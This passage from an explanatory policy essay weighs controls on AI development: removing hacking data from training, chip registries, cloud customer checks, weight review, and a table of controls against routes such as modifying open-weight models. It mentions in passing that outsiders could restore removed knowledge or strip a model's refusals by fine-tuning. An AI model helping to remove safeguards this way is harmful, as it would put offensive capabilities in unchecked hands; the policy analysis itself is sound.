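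After the removal, the model failed 19% of the test, up from 9.5%. But it was still far better at hacking than the model it replaced, and the British testers at AISI found it comparable to Claude Mythos 5 on simulated networks. This may be because hacking is so close to ordinary programming. A model that can find and repair a bug has learned most of what it needs to exploit one, whatever its developer leaves out. The method might work better for pathogens, where more of the knowledge is specialised. Either way, an outsider with the missing material could try to put it back by fine-tuning, though this takes more work than removing refusals. Leaving the material out is a worthwhile precaution, but Moonshot's result gives little reason to think that it makes a model safe to publish.

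### What the controls cost everyone else

The burden depends largely on how small a system a rule covers. A registry of clusters above 16 H100s affects companies, universities and a few rich enthusiasts. Customer checks that start at 10²⁵ operations would affect people who spend millions of dollars, and it is reasonable to ask them for identification. If the checks started with the first rented chip, every student who trained a toy model would have to explain it, and the cloud company would keep a file on each student's work. Rahman rejects general monitoring of internet traffic partly because it would intrude on many people and catch almost nobody.

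Research would suffer most under Scher and colleagues' plan. A university group would need approval for any run that costs more than $10,000 to $21,000, and could then use only methods from an approved list. Open Athena's project would be illegal because of both its size and its research. Reviewing weights before release would harm research less, because it delays a model without preventing the work. But safety researchers also rely on open weights, and a slow review would leave them studying old models.

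The effects on competition are harder to judge because companies have so much to gain from the argument. Uren cites a source close to the Trump administration who told Axios that the leading laboratories or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models every few months. Nvidia, which also has money at stake, has campaigned against a ban. A ban would protect companies that sell access to closed models. A testing rule that held open and closed models to the same standard would protect them much less, particularly if the government paid for the tests. Chip tracking gives no laboratory much advantage over another, although customer checks would be more expensive for smaller cloud companies than for Amazon.

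### A small model that is already public

The table sets the controls against the four routes.

| Control | Training from scratch | Pooling hardware | Modifying an open-weight model | Building an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registry of chips and clusters | Hinders large runs | Hinders large runs | Only if the model needs a large cluster | Only if the model needs a large cluster |
| Location checks | Only with smuggled chips | Only with smuggled chips | Only with smuggled chips | Only with smuggled chips |
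| Operating licences | Could block it on new chips | Could block it on new chips | Could block it on new data-centre chips | Could block it on new data-centre chips |
| Cloud customer checks | Hinder large rented runs | Hinder it if participants rent | Very little | Very little |
| Review and export limits on weights | No effect | No effect | Keep some future models away | Keep some future models away |
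| Removing dangerous training data | No effect | No effect | Makes future models less useful for harm | Makes future models less useful for harm |

None of these controls affects a small model that people have already downloaded. It runs on a laptop or a gaming card, which no registry or licensing proposal here covers, and its owner doesn't need a cloud company. It is too late to review the model, and removing material from a later model's training data doesn't change it. A government could make websites take the weights down, which would reduce new downloads, but existing copies would still work. To reach those, it would have to monitor ordinary people's computers. Scher and colleagues, who would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations, doubt that such monitoring is possible and think it would be wrong.
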